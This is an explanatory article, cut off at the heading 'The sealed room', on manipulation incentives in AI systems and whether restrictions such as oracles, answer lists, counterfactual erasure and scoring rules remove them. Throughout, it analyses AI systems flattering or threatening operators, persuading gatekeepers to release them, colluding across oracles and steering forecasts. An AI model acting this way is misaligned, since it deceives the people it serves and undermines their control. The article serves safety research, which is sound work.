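# Manipulation incentives in advanced AI systems and whether restricting their actions can remove them

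## What a manipulation incentive is and what restricting actions can do about it

Developers train and correct many AI systems through people's judgements. Paid raters score a language model's answers, users like or ignore the posts a recommender picks, and staff at a company can retrain an agent or shut it down. A system whose score depends on what a person thinks can raise that score by doing its task better or by changing the person. It has a manipulation incentive when changing the person would raise its score. One proposed remedy is to restrict the system's actions, for example by letting it only answer questions or choose from a fixed list of moves. Such a limit may remove the incentive to manipulate people, or it may remove only the means. In some cases it also gives the system a new incentive to get the limit lifted.

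Suppose an assistant tracks a software project and writes a weekly report for the manager, who gives each report an approval score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the assistant towards whatever earns approval. The project is running late. A truthful report disappoints the manager and gets a mediocre score, while a report that praises the manager's planning gets a better score, even though the project is just as late.

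The manager here is the operator, meaning a person who instructs, rewards, corrects or can shut down an AI system. The approval score is the reward. The assistant's action space is the set of outputs it can produce, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses among them in each situation. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one report or a whole project, after which the operator decides the reward and the system starts afresh. A restriction is any limit that removes actions from the action space or prevents the system from carrying them out. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the observed reward, which the system receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. Praising the manager raises the observed reward but not the intended one.

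### Four features of manipulation

Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation between humans is, and AI researchers haven't settled on one definition either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) maps the possible definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its influence serves its objective. Carroll and colleagues use the word without making any claim about minds or moral status. One could test for intent by changing how the person responds. For example, if an assistant has been influencing a manager with praise, and it switches to another tactic that works when the manager stops responding to praise, its influence looks systematic. Covertness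 is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is hard to define because it requires a baseline against which the person is worse off. People change without AI, and some of the changes AI systems cause are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed.

Other definitions keep some of these features and drop others. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call a system's communication manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message bypassed rational deliberation, the human came to have a faulty mental state, or the human faced a penalty from the system for not complying. This definition requires neither intent nor harm, and it covers open threats. Carroll and colleagues would class an open threat as coercion, since the victim knows what is going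 on. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also separate coercion from manipulation, which they define as persuasion that circumvents a person's capacity to reason. They consider this process always harmful, whether or not the outcome is bad. The EU's AI Act prohibits such practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for language models, requires covert influence towards the manipulator's goals, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that the user must not know the objective.

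Threats and compliments both affect an AI system's reward by influencing its operator. The exact boundary of manipulation therefore matters less for restrictions, and the broad sense that Kenton and colleagues use is more convenient.

An incentive does not guarantee manipulation. A system may fail to act on it because it has had too little data or training, lacks the capacity, or is stuck in a policy that no small change improves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learner would pick it up at above-chance rates with enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does it.

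Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised system has a tiny chance of behaving in a maximally manipulative way. More realistically, a language model can copy manipulative behaviour from the novels and web pages in its training data. They still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

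*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) shows that the link between incentive and behaviour can be weak. The study ran six frontier language models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, varying the instructions, the incentive and the difficulty of the task. In a bargaining game, two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they declared, and the penalty for misstating a valuation was 0, 80 or 250. Changing the penalty affected the rate of lying about twice as much as changing the instructions did. In a sales task and a debate task, the incentive had little effect and difficulty had the most. In an email-sorting task, the prompt told the model that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance metric. When the prompt also permitted manipulation, four of the six models buried those messages over 25 percentage points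 more often than other messages, while Claude buried both at the same rate in nearly every condition. The study is weaker evidence about systems that operators train on approval, because its incentives were only stated in prompts, whereas a reward during training changes the policy itself.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for incentives before anyone trains anything. A causal influence diagram is a graph with nodes for the decisions a system makes, the utilities it optimises, and whatever else matters in its environment. Arrows show what affects what, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. For the assistant the relevant part is short:

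report → manager's opinion → approval score

An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence a variable that lies on a causal path from the system's decision to its reward. The exact definition uses a thought experiment. Take an optimal policy and hold the report fixed, but let the manager's opinion be whatever it would have been after some other report $d$. The system has an instrumental control incentive on that opinion, $X$, if the swap changes the expected reward whichever optimal policy one starts from:

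$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a, X(d)) \,\big|\, o\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(a, X(a)) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

Here $a$ is the report that the optimal policy picks, $X(a)$ and $X(d)$ are the opinions that would follow reports $a$ and $d$, $R$ is the total reward, and $o$ is what the system observes before it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

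A system has a manipulation incentive only if it can influence something and would gain from doing so. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but usually has no way to bring it about. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use this case in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* to argue against an earlier definition, which counted the resignation as an incentive merely because it would be useful.

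With human feedback, both parts of a manipulation incentive are nearly always present. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, note that a person has to observe behaviour before evaluating it, so the behaviour can influence the person who determines the feedback, even in a single-step interaction. Some well-known remedies don't remove this incentive. Giving the operator a second AI system that flags inaccuracies and warns of manipulation attempts may well make manipulation harder, but the assistant's behaviour can still affect the feedback through the operator's preferences, and the assistant now has an incentive to deceive the second system as well.

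An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing might affect another. So a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, as Everitt and colleagues note in their reward-tampering paper. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Nor does it distinguish informing from manipulating, because a truthful report also wins approval by changing what the manager believes.

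### Deleting an action, cutting the path, hiding the path

The simplest restriction removes the manipulative action, for example by preventing the assistant from sending threats. This removes an opportunity, meaning an available action that would in fact manipulate the operator. Both arrows remain, because the manager still reads something, forms an opinion and gives a score.

Cutting the path is more drastic, because it leaves the system no way to affect its reward through the operator. One could cut the arrow from the operator to the reward, but that changes the system's objective. For a content recommender, for example, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks with those predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing by shifting the user's opinions. Limits on actions can only cut the arrow into the operator, and narrowing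 the channel is not enough, because a system that can output only "yes" or "no" can still influence its reader.

Cutting that arrow completely actually removes the incentive, and Carroll and colleagues mention an action space that cannot affect humans as one way to do this. But it also makes the system less useful, because a report can inform the manager only by changing what the manager believes. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. It is designed to have an incentive to influence the students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not pursue that incentive.

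Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find the same trade-off in a formal setting where a person's preferences change and the system can affect them. They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Each one either leads to undesirable influence or is overly cautious, and some are so cautious that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing. They think this suggests that a straightforward solution may not exist, but they don't prove it.

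Hiding the path by which a system could gain reward through manipulation changes the model in which the system optimises, but not the world itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) sets out a method that computes the reward as if the sensitive part of the environment, such as a user's preferences, were in the state it would have reached under some default action. An assistant trained this way would be scored as if its flattery had not affected its manager, so flattery would gain it nothing. Farquhar and colleagues determine incentives from the model for which the trained system is optimal, so in their terms the incentive is gone. But the real manager is still just as open to flattery, and the system may still affect the manager as a side effect. The method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, and Farquhar and colleagues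 call proving that an open challenge.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that an incentive has no effect on a system's behaviour if it does not enter the system's decision problem. Hiding an incentive may still not be enough, because what enters the decision problem depends on the whole training arrangement. Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which a learner could improve its later scores by changing the data it would face. Under ordinary training methods, the learner ignored this option. They then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With the same performance metric, learners could now fail the tests at high rates by using the option, because the outer loop selected them on results that the inner training never took into account.

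### The value of release

An example with invented approval scores illustrates the difference between opportunity and incentive. The assistant can threaten the manager for a score of 0.9, flatter the manager for 0.8, or report truthfully for 0.6. It picks the highest-scoring action still available.

| Permitted actions | Action chosen | Approval | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| threaten, flatter, report truthfully | threaten | 0.9 | 0 |
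| flatter, report truthfully | flatter | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| report truthfully | report truthfully | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The value of release is the difference between the best score with the full action space $A$ and the best score with the restricted one $B$:

$$V = \max_{a \in A} r(a) - \max_{a \in B} r(a)$$

If the operator bans threats, the assistant switches to flattery and loses only 0.1. If the operator bans flattery as well, the assistant reports truthfully, and the value of release rises to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. (Banning flattery first would have changed nothing, since the assistant was making threats anyway.) Removing further actions can never lower $V$. So the assistant behaves best in the row where it would gain most from getting the restriction lifted.

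$V$ counts the gain from any deleted action, manipulative or not. If the operator had also deleted an honest action worth 0.95, such as fixing the delay, $V$ would be 0.35, and an assistant released from the restriction would fix the delay. $V$ therefore measures a leftover manipulation incentive only when the deleted actions are manipulative, as in the table.

A real system has far more than three actions. Nobody can delete "flattery" from English the way one deletes a row from a table, and a report that the filter misses might score 0.79. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, says to expect this when the system searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours of the banned action, and the designers lack a complete specification of what they value there. If a system that maximises happiness is forbidden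 to administer heroin, it is very likely to find some other drug or trick with much the same effect. The problem disappears in tic-tac-toe, because one can check every square. Flattery is much closer to the heroin case. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the original. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends listing what the system may do, in conservative categories, instead of adding to a list of what it may not do.

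### Gaming the feedback and getting the limits lifted

Kenton and colleagues are particularly concerned about two forms of manipulation by language agents, their name for systems that can act only by producing text. In the first, feedback tampering, the system manipulates a human into giving it more positive feedback, as in the flattering report. In the second, the system persuades a human gatekeeper to widen its action space, for instance by granting it free access to the internet or control of physical machinery. Kenton and colleagues consider text-only systems arguably safer than systems that act directly in the world, but a sufficiently intelligent one might persuade people to remove the restriction that makes it safer.

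The value of release helps determine when that would be worthwhile. Suppose the assistant may only report truthfully, but can add a paragraph arguing for wider permissions. This irritates the manager, who scores that report 0.5 instead of 0.6. With probability $p$ the manager agrees, and the assistant then gets 0.9 instead of 0.6 on each of the $k$ remaining reports in the episode. Asking once loses 0.1 and gains $0.3pk$ on average, so it is worthwhile when $pk$ exceeds one third. With ten reports to go, a chance of success above about 3.3% is enough. If the episode ends with the current report, $k$ is zero and asking is never worthwhile.

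Even if a system would gain a lot from being released, that potential gain is harmless by itself. It becomes an incentive to manipulate the gatekeeper when some permitted action can shift the gatekeeper's decision and the system would benefit before the period over which its reward is counted ends. A rule against false statements would not block the system from arguing for wider permissions if its argument were entirely true, which it could be.

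### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions in use or under discussion differ in which actions they remove and when they apply. Under most of them, a person still reads and judges the AI system's output.

- A text-only limit lets the system write but gives it no direct control over machines, accounts or money.
- A banned list removes named actions and leaves everything else.
- A permitted list, or fixed menu, removes everything except the named actions.
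- A sandbox limits the ways in which an agent can directly influence the world, as Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes it.
- An approval gate holds back an action until a person has agreed to it.
- A cap on autonomy prohibits long unsupervised sequences of actions; *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) favours this because developers can define a system's actions in advance, whereas the states of an open-ended world are hard to define or observe.
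- A sealed episode closes off outside influence until the operator has settled the reward.
- An oracle is a system whose only permitted action is to answer questions.

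## Theory: systems that may only answer questions

An oracle can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Proposals usually put it in a box, meaning a computer with no network connection or attached machinery, so that it has no other way to affect the world. The obvious objection is that a reader can remove these restrictions.

### Role-plays and an early analysis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried out this objection in an informal role-play. One player plays the AI and the other plays a Gatekeeper, and they exchange text messages for two hours. The AI player wins if the Gatekeeper types a phrase that sets the AI free. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the Gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, and the AI player may not use real bribes or threats of physical harm. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut up and do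 the impossible!* that he won two games as the AI, for stakes of $10 and $20. After people began offering him thousands of dollars, he played three more, winning one and losing two.

Three wins in five games is weak evidence. One person did all the persuading, the Gatekeepers volunteered, and both sides agreed never to reveal what they had said, so nobody can check why three of them gave in. Opening an imaginary box also has far less serious consequences than opening a real one. The games are evidence against the claim that nobody who has firmly resolved to refuse will change their mind over a text chat, but they give no usable estimate of how often people would.

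Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, found considerable difficulties even with oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. One is social engineering, since an advanced oracle could guess each reader's weaknesses and exploit them. Selfless readers would be no safer, because the oracle could tempt them with a world without war or disease. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list safeguards that researchers had proposed, including physical isolation, yes-or-no answers, a simulated world in which to observe the oracle, and a reset after each question to prevent a long campaign of manipulation.

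### One answer that leads to release

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the worry into a decision problem with a single step. An operator asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from the set

$$\{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e\}.$$

The outputs $o_1$ to $o_n$ are ordinary answers, good and bad, after which the episode ends. The output $e$ is an answer that eventually leads to the oracle's release. It might be a bribe, a threat, or seemingly helpful advice whose effects on the world free the oracle. Release brings the highest possible reward, and all the ordinary answers bring strictly less.

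The solution is for the oracle to output $e$. Even a perfect box doesn't change this, because it only guarantees that nothing but answers gets out, and $e$ is an answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that such an answer exists and that a real system would find it, without estimating how likely either is. They make these assumptions, and treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. The model also applies only if being released would earn the oracle more reward. It would if a free system could, say, take over whatever computes its score, but not if the operator has already settled the reward, which is the idea behind sealed episodes.

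### The low-bandwidth oracle

One remedy is to remove $e$. A low-bandwidth oracle may answer only from a list $L = \{l_1, \dots, l_m\}$ that the operator has vetted. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released.

The reward is still higher for $e$ than for any item on the list, though, so the value of release is positive, and if a vetting error let $e$ back onto the list, the oracle would choose it. The low-bandwidth oracle therefore removes the opportunity but leaves the incentive intact, and its safety depends on three conditions.

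The list of answers must contain no dangerous ones. An operator can check 32 answers, but not every possible paragraph. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length $K$ of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. That length depends on the readers, so finding it requires experiments with people.

The operator must also settle the reward for each question before asking the next. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers, each harmless, that together lead to its release. Two oracles can also produce a harmful combination of harmless answers. Suppose the operator is confident that each of the $2^5 = 32$ possible 5-bit messages is safe. To answer a question with 1,024 possible answers, the operator has one oracle supply the first 5 bits and another the last 5. Each half is one of the 32 messages considered safe, but the operator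 reads one of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Nobody has vetted these combinations, and one can be dangerous even if neither half is.

If the operator can't judge one half of an answer until the other arrives, both oracles get their reward together, and each does best by supplying half of a message that gets them both released. They can coordinate without a separate channel if each can work out what the other will do. The operator can prevent this by checking the first half, giving that oracle its reward and shutting it down before starting the other. This works only for questions that split into parts the operator can verify one at a time.

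Finally, answers must not make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a list of companies, where the question is which share will do best over the next week. If $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week, a suitable reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}.$$

With five companies on the list, the oracle earns a reward of 1 for naming the best one, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst. Suppose that without any forecast, company A would rise by 5% and company B by 4%. If investors react to the oracle's answer by adding half a percentage point to whichever company it names, only A is a winning answer, since B would reach 4.5%. If they add three points, naming B lifts it to 7%, ahead of A. Either answer then earns the full reward, and the oracle decides which company wins. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question top answer preserving if the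 best answer is the same as it would have been had the oracle left the answer blank. The question meets this definition in the half-point case but not in the three-point case.

They also propose using the design for goals that nobody can write down. To find a promising research project, a funder could pay for the one the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's assessment can be entirely subjective. But a score that depends on an opinion brings back the problem of the flattering report, because the highest-scoring project may be the one that best impresses its assessors. Vetting the list for answers that lead to release wouldn't catch such a project.

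### Checking answers by program

Short lists make an oracle safer but much less useful. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can, in general, replace them by blocking the harmful answers of an oracle that is free to write anything. Suppose a procedure $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ could decide, for every program $R$ and every input $D$, whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm people. For any program $T$ and input $I$, we can write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and then, if $T$ halts, carries out some harmful act. The new program harms people exactly when $T$ halts on $I$, so $\text{Harm}$ could decide whether any program halts on any input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this, so $\text{Harm}$ can't exist.

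To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program and that its programming language contains at least one harmful instruction.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single procedure can be right about every program, which is less than the title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that engineers predict the behaviour of particular programs every day, and that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with some positive rate of error, and that formal verification works for restricted classes of program. But they argue that a system confined to such a class couldn't help with problems as hard as epidemics or poverty.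 They don't prove this, and CSER answers that the problems people care about aren't arbitrary either.

The theorem matters even less for oracles. A checker can block every answer it can't show to be harmless without contradicting the theorem, though it will also block some harmless answers. A low-bandwidth oracle's list of allowed answers is a crude version of such a checker. Vetting an answer is hard mainly because it requires predicting what people will do after reading it, which would be hard even if every program halted.

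In mathematics, answers can be checked without predicting how readers will respond to them. The operator could accept only proofs that a simple program has verified, and that program would reject a false theorem however persuasively it was presented. Sarma and Hay come close to proposing this. They treat computer algebra systems, which carry out symbolic calculations, as primitive oracles for mathematics, and recommend joining them to theorem provers, where every proof must proceed from formal axioms by steps that the machine can check.

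How much influence the oracle retains depends on what the operator reads. If the operator chose the statement in advance and learns only that the checker accepted a proof, the oracle has conveyed one bit of true information. Reading the proof itself lets the oracle convey much more, because a theorem can have many valid proofs, some of them thousands of lines long, and the choice among them could carry a message without failing the check. Sarma and Hay raise the related worry that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in a mathematical oracle to give its users answers that are hard to verify.

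Proof-checking can also reduce the incentive itself, if the checker rather than a person assigns the reward. An oracle that can find a proof already earns the full reward, so release would add nothing. If it can't prove a statement, release might still increase its reward, for instance by letting it tamper with the checker. Most questions that people want to ask, such as whether a drug will work, can't be settled by proof.

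### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design leaves $e$ available but makes it worthless to the oracle. They start from a version that is safe but useless, in which the operator switches the oracle off after each answer, before anyone reads the answer. Release would come too late to affect the reward. Any judgement of whether the answer was right would also come too late, so the oracle has no reason to be accurate.

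So they add a lottery. With some small probability an erasure, $E$, takes place. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the true value of the quantity in question, $F$, and scores the answer $o$ against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero, its episode ends, and only then does the operator read the answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a scoring rule. When someone reads the answer there is no reward to gain, and when there is a reward nobody reads the answer. An answer designed to win over its reader therefore earns nothing for it. In an erasure it is merely a bad forecast.

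The scoring rule has to make accuracy pay. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true expectation, $o = \mathbb{E}(F)$. For any strictly convex differentiable function $g$, the following rule is proper:

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o).$$

To see why, let $\mu$ be the expectation of $F$. The expected score is $g(o) + (\mu - o)g'(o)$, which is the height at $\mu$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when $o = \mu$. With $g(o) = o^2$, the score is $-(F-o)^2$, a penalty for squared error, plus a term the oracle can't influence. If a profit will be 2 or 10 with equal probability, a forecast of 6 has an expected penalty of 16, while a forecast of 8 has one of 20.

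Applying the rule to the oracle gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F, o) \mid E].$$

Nobody reads $o$ in an erasure, so $F$ doesn't depend on it there, and the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. The probability $P(E)$ scales the reward but doesn't change which answer maximises it, so erasures can be rare, but they must be unpredictable. If the oracle knew that no erasure was coming, every answer would earn zero, and the reward would no longer favour an honest answer over $e$.

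This design does not limit the length of answers, unlike the low-bandwidth design. The operator can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, or ask for the most likely outcome and its probability.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with forecasts of company profits that partly confirm themselves. When the oracle's forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 6. Publishing that answer changes the profit to

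$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8.$$

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would score better with a forecast that makes itself true. For example, if publishing a forecast $x$ leads to an outcome of $4.2 + 0.6x$, solving $x = 4.2 + 0.6x$ gives $x = 10.5$, a forecast that is exactly right only because the oracle published it.

In their experiment, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if the forecasts stayed hidden. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecasts were erased, and its squared error in those episodes fell to zero. It still made errors when forecasts were published, because it was predicting profits in a world without forecasts. By the rule above, a perfectly trained network would then miss each company's profit by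 30% of what it would have been with the forecast hidden, giving a mean squared error of about 19 over the 26 companies. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of the design but doesn't test its safety, since the network could output only a number and couldn't choose anything like $e$.

### What the counterfactual design costs

The automated system must be able to score every answer without human help. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is pointless unless, when an erasure happens, someone tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. That system must also resist manipulation. A plain number is unlikely to corrupt the scoring program, but a long text might contain an exploit, which would earn a high score in exactly the episodes where nobody reads the answer.

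Rare erasures also slow learning. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, the operator has to ask a hundred questions for each training example. More frequent erasures speed up learning, but each one leaves the operator without an answer.

The gap between 6 and 7.8 also matters. Someone deciding whether to issue a public warning may want to know what would happen without one, and the counterfactual oracle is ideal for that. But it gives the wrong number to anyone who wants to know what will happen after publication. The operator could easily correct the answer if they knew how readers would respond, but that response is often the hardest thing to predict.

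A second oracle can undo the design. Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's answer about the company, and the operator, who still needs a forecast, asks another oracle and publishes its answer of 6. The profit becomes 7.8, and the scoring system compares the hidden answer with that figure. If the first oracle anticipates this, it will answer 7.8 instead of 6. Its forecast then includes the effect of people reading an oracle's answer, which the erasure was supposed to exclude. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule, nobody may ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. An organisation with several oracles and an urgent question might find this rule hard to follow.

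### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Researchers have since asked whether a better scoring rule could make published forecasts honest without hiding any of them. A forecast is performative if it influences what it predicts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. The profit forecast of 10.5 is a fixed point and also earns the best score, but this coincidence depends on the outcome being certain. When the outcome is uncertain, the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point.

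Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run, and readers react so that the true probability becomes $0.24 + 0.4p$. (The numbers are invented.) A forecast of 40% is the only fixed point, because $0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40$. Its expected squared-error penalty is 0.240. A forecast of 20% has the lowest possible expected penalty, 0.232, so the oracle does best by publishing 20% even though it can predict that the true probability will then be 32%.

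The reason is that strictly proper scoring rules, under which only an honest forecast is optimal when forecasts have no influence, give higher scores on average when the outcome is closer to certain. A forecaster with influence can therefore score higher by making the world more predictable, even if its forecast is somewhat less accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one fixed point exists and another forecast scores higher than it. Under mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

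For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to honesty as one likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. However, the penalty for a slightly wrong forecast may be vastly larger near two thirds than near one half, which makes the rule impractical for training. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can achieve this level of honesty for questions with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had reached a similar diagnosis for yes-or-no forecasts and found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

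Even an honest forecaster may be able to choose which outcome becomes likely. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, readers' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all self-confirming. The squared-error penalty is the same at 10% and 90%, and higher at 60%, so the score doesn't favour the forecast under which the bank probably survives over the one under which it probably fails. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider training that holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then updates the probabilities and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to fixed points, and which one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on which scores best.

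Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome for each action the readers might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works, any unconditional forecast is wrong, because a high one triggers distancing that prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever policymakers do. This approach works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on, and nothing else influences both that action and the outcome.

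Conditional forecasts bring back manipulation by a different route, because the forecaster can now influence which action people take. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats a small example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. An operator wants a good outcome and can choose action A, which achieves it with probability 50%, or action B, which achieves it with probability 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens after the chosen action. If it reports honestly, the operator picks A, and the expected score is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If it reports only 20% for A, the operator picks B, and the expected score rises to

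$$0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75 \approx -0.56.$$

Failure is easier to predict than a 50-50 outcome, so the forecaster steers the operator away from the better option by reporting a single false number. Any filter for manipulative language would let that number through.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single forecaster and the operator always takes the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved a broader impossibility result for classical scoring rules and offered two ways around it. The first ties part of the forecaster's reward to the operator's own utility, which requires the operator to specify that utility. The second scores the forecast with an unbiased estimate of its distance from the distribution that the forecast brings about.

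Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each with the difference between its own score and the average of the others'. Steering the operator to a more predictable action raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster benefits from it. In the example, suppose one forecaster reports 20% for A while the other honestly reports 50%, and the operator uses the more favourable forecast for each action. The operator still picks A, and the liar scores about −0.92 against the honest forecaster's −0.69, which leaves it 0.22 behind. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum scoring can achieve this result.

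He also trained small networks in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary training, the networks learned to steer the operator towards predictable actions, and the operator's gains levelled off. With zero-sum training, the gains kept rising, and networks that had already learned to steer stopped doing so. The main theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. They also cover only the rewards from the scoring rule, so two forecasters that could both gain from release, like the pair that split a 10-bit message, would still have a reason to cooperate.

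### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these rules assume a forecaster that searches for whatever scores best, including by influencing people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to avoid training such a forecaster. They want to make it very unlikely that the system develops goals, whereas older work on oracles tried to contain a system that already had them.

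Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Its training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing that happens after it gives an answer may affect training or the choice of future Predictors. Because it learns from data collected beforehand, people can read all its answers, whereas the counterfactual oracle learns from events that follow its answers, so the answers it learns from must be erased before anyone reads them. The training data also record most texts as claims that somebody made, so the Predictor treats people's expressions of goals as facts to explain, not as behavior to imitate.

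A separate layer of software, the deployment layer, decides what to do with the Predictor's estimates. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor forecasts its consequences, and the deployment layer compares them with safety thresholds before allowing the patch. The Predictor's answers go through a similar check. If the Predictor estimates that releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with withholding it, the system withholds it.

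Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, under assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous Predictors are. They argue that such Predictors are rare because they would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that pattern. Hudson lists generalisation as one way that steering could arise without being rewarded, since a model trained only on historical data might start to steer once it can influence outcomes. The proof makes this improbable only if the rarity assumption holds for real networks. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the data processing but do not yet have a finished algorithm. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

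The ban on feedback would also be hard to follow in practice. A company that compared several Predictors and kept the one its customers liked best would be selecting Predictors by the effects of their answers, even if no training run did so.

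## Theory: ending the episode before outside influence can pay

The counterfactual oracle can't handle questions where a person has to judge the answer, such as whether a research plan is promising. Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) lets a person read and score every answer, but keeps that person in a locked room until the scoring is over. It is "myopic" because it optimises only the current episode's reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced the design, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refined it and added two variants.

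### The sealed room

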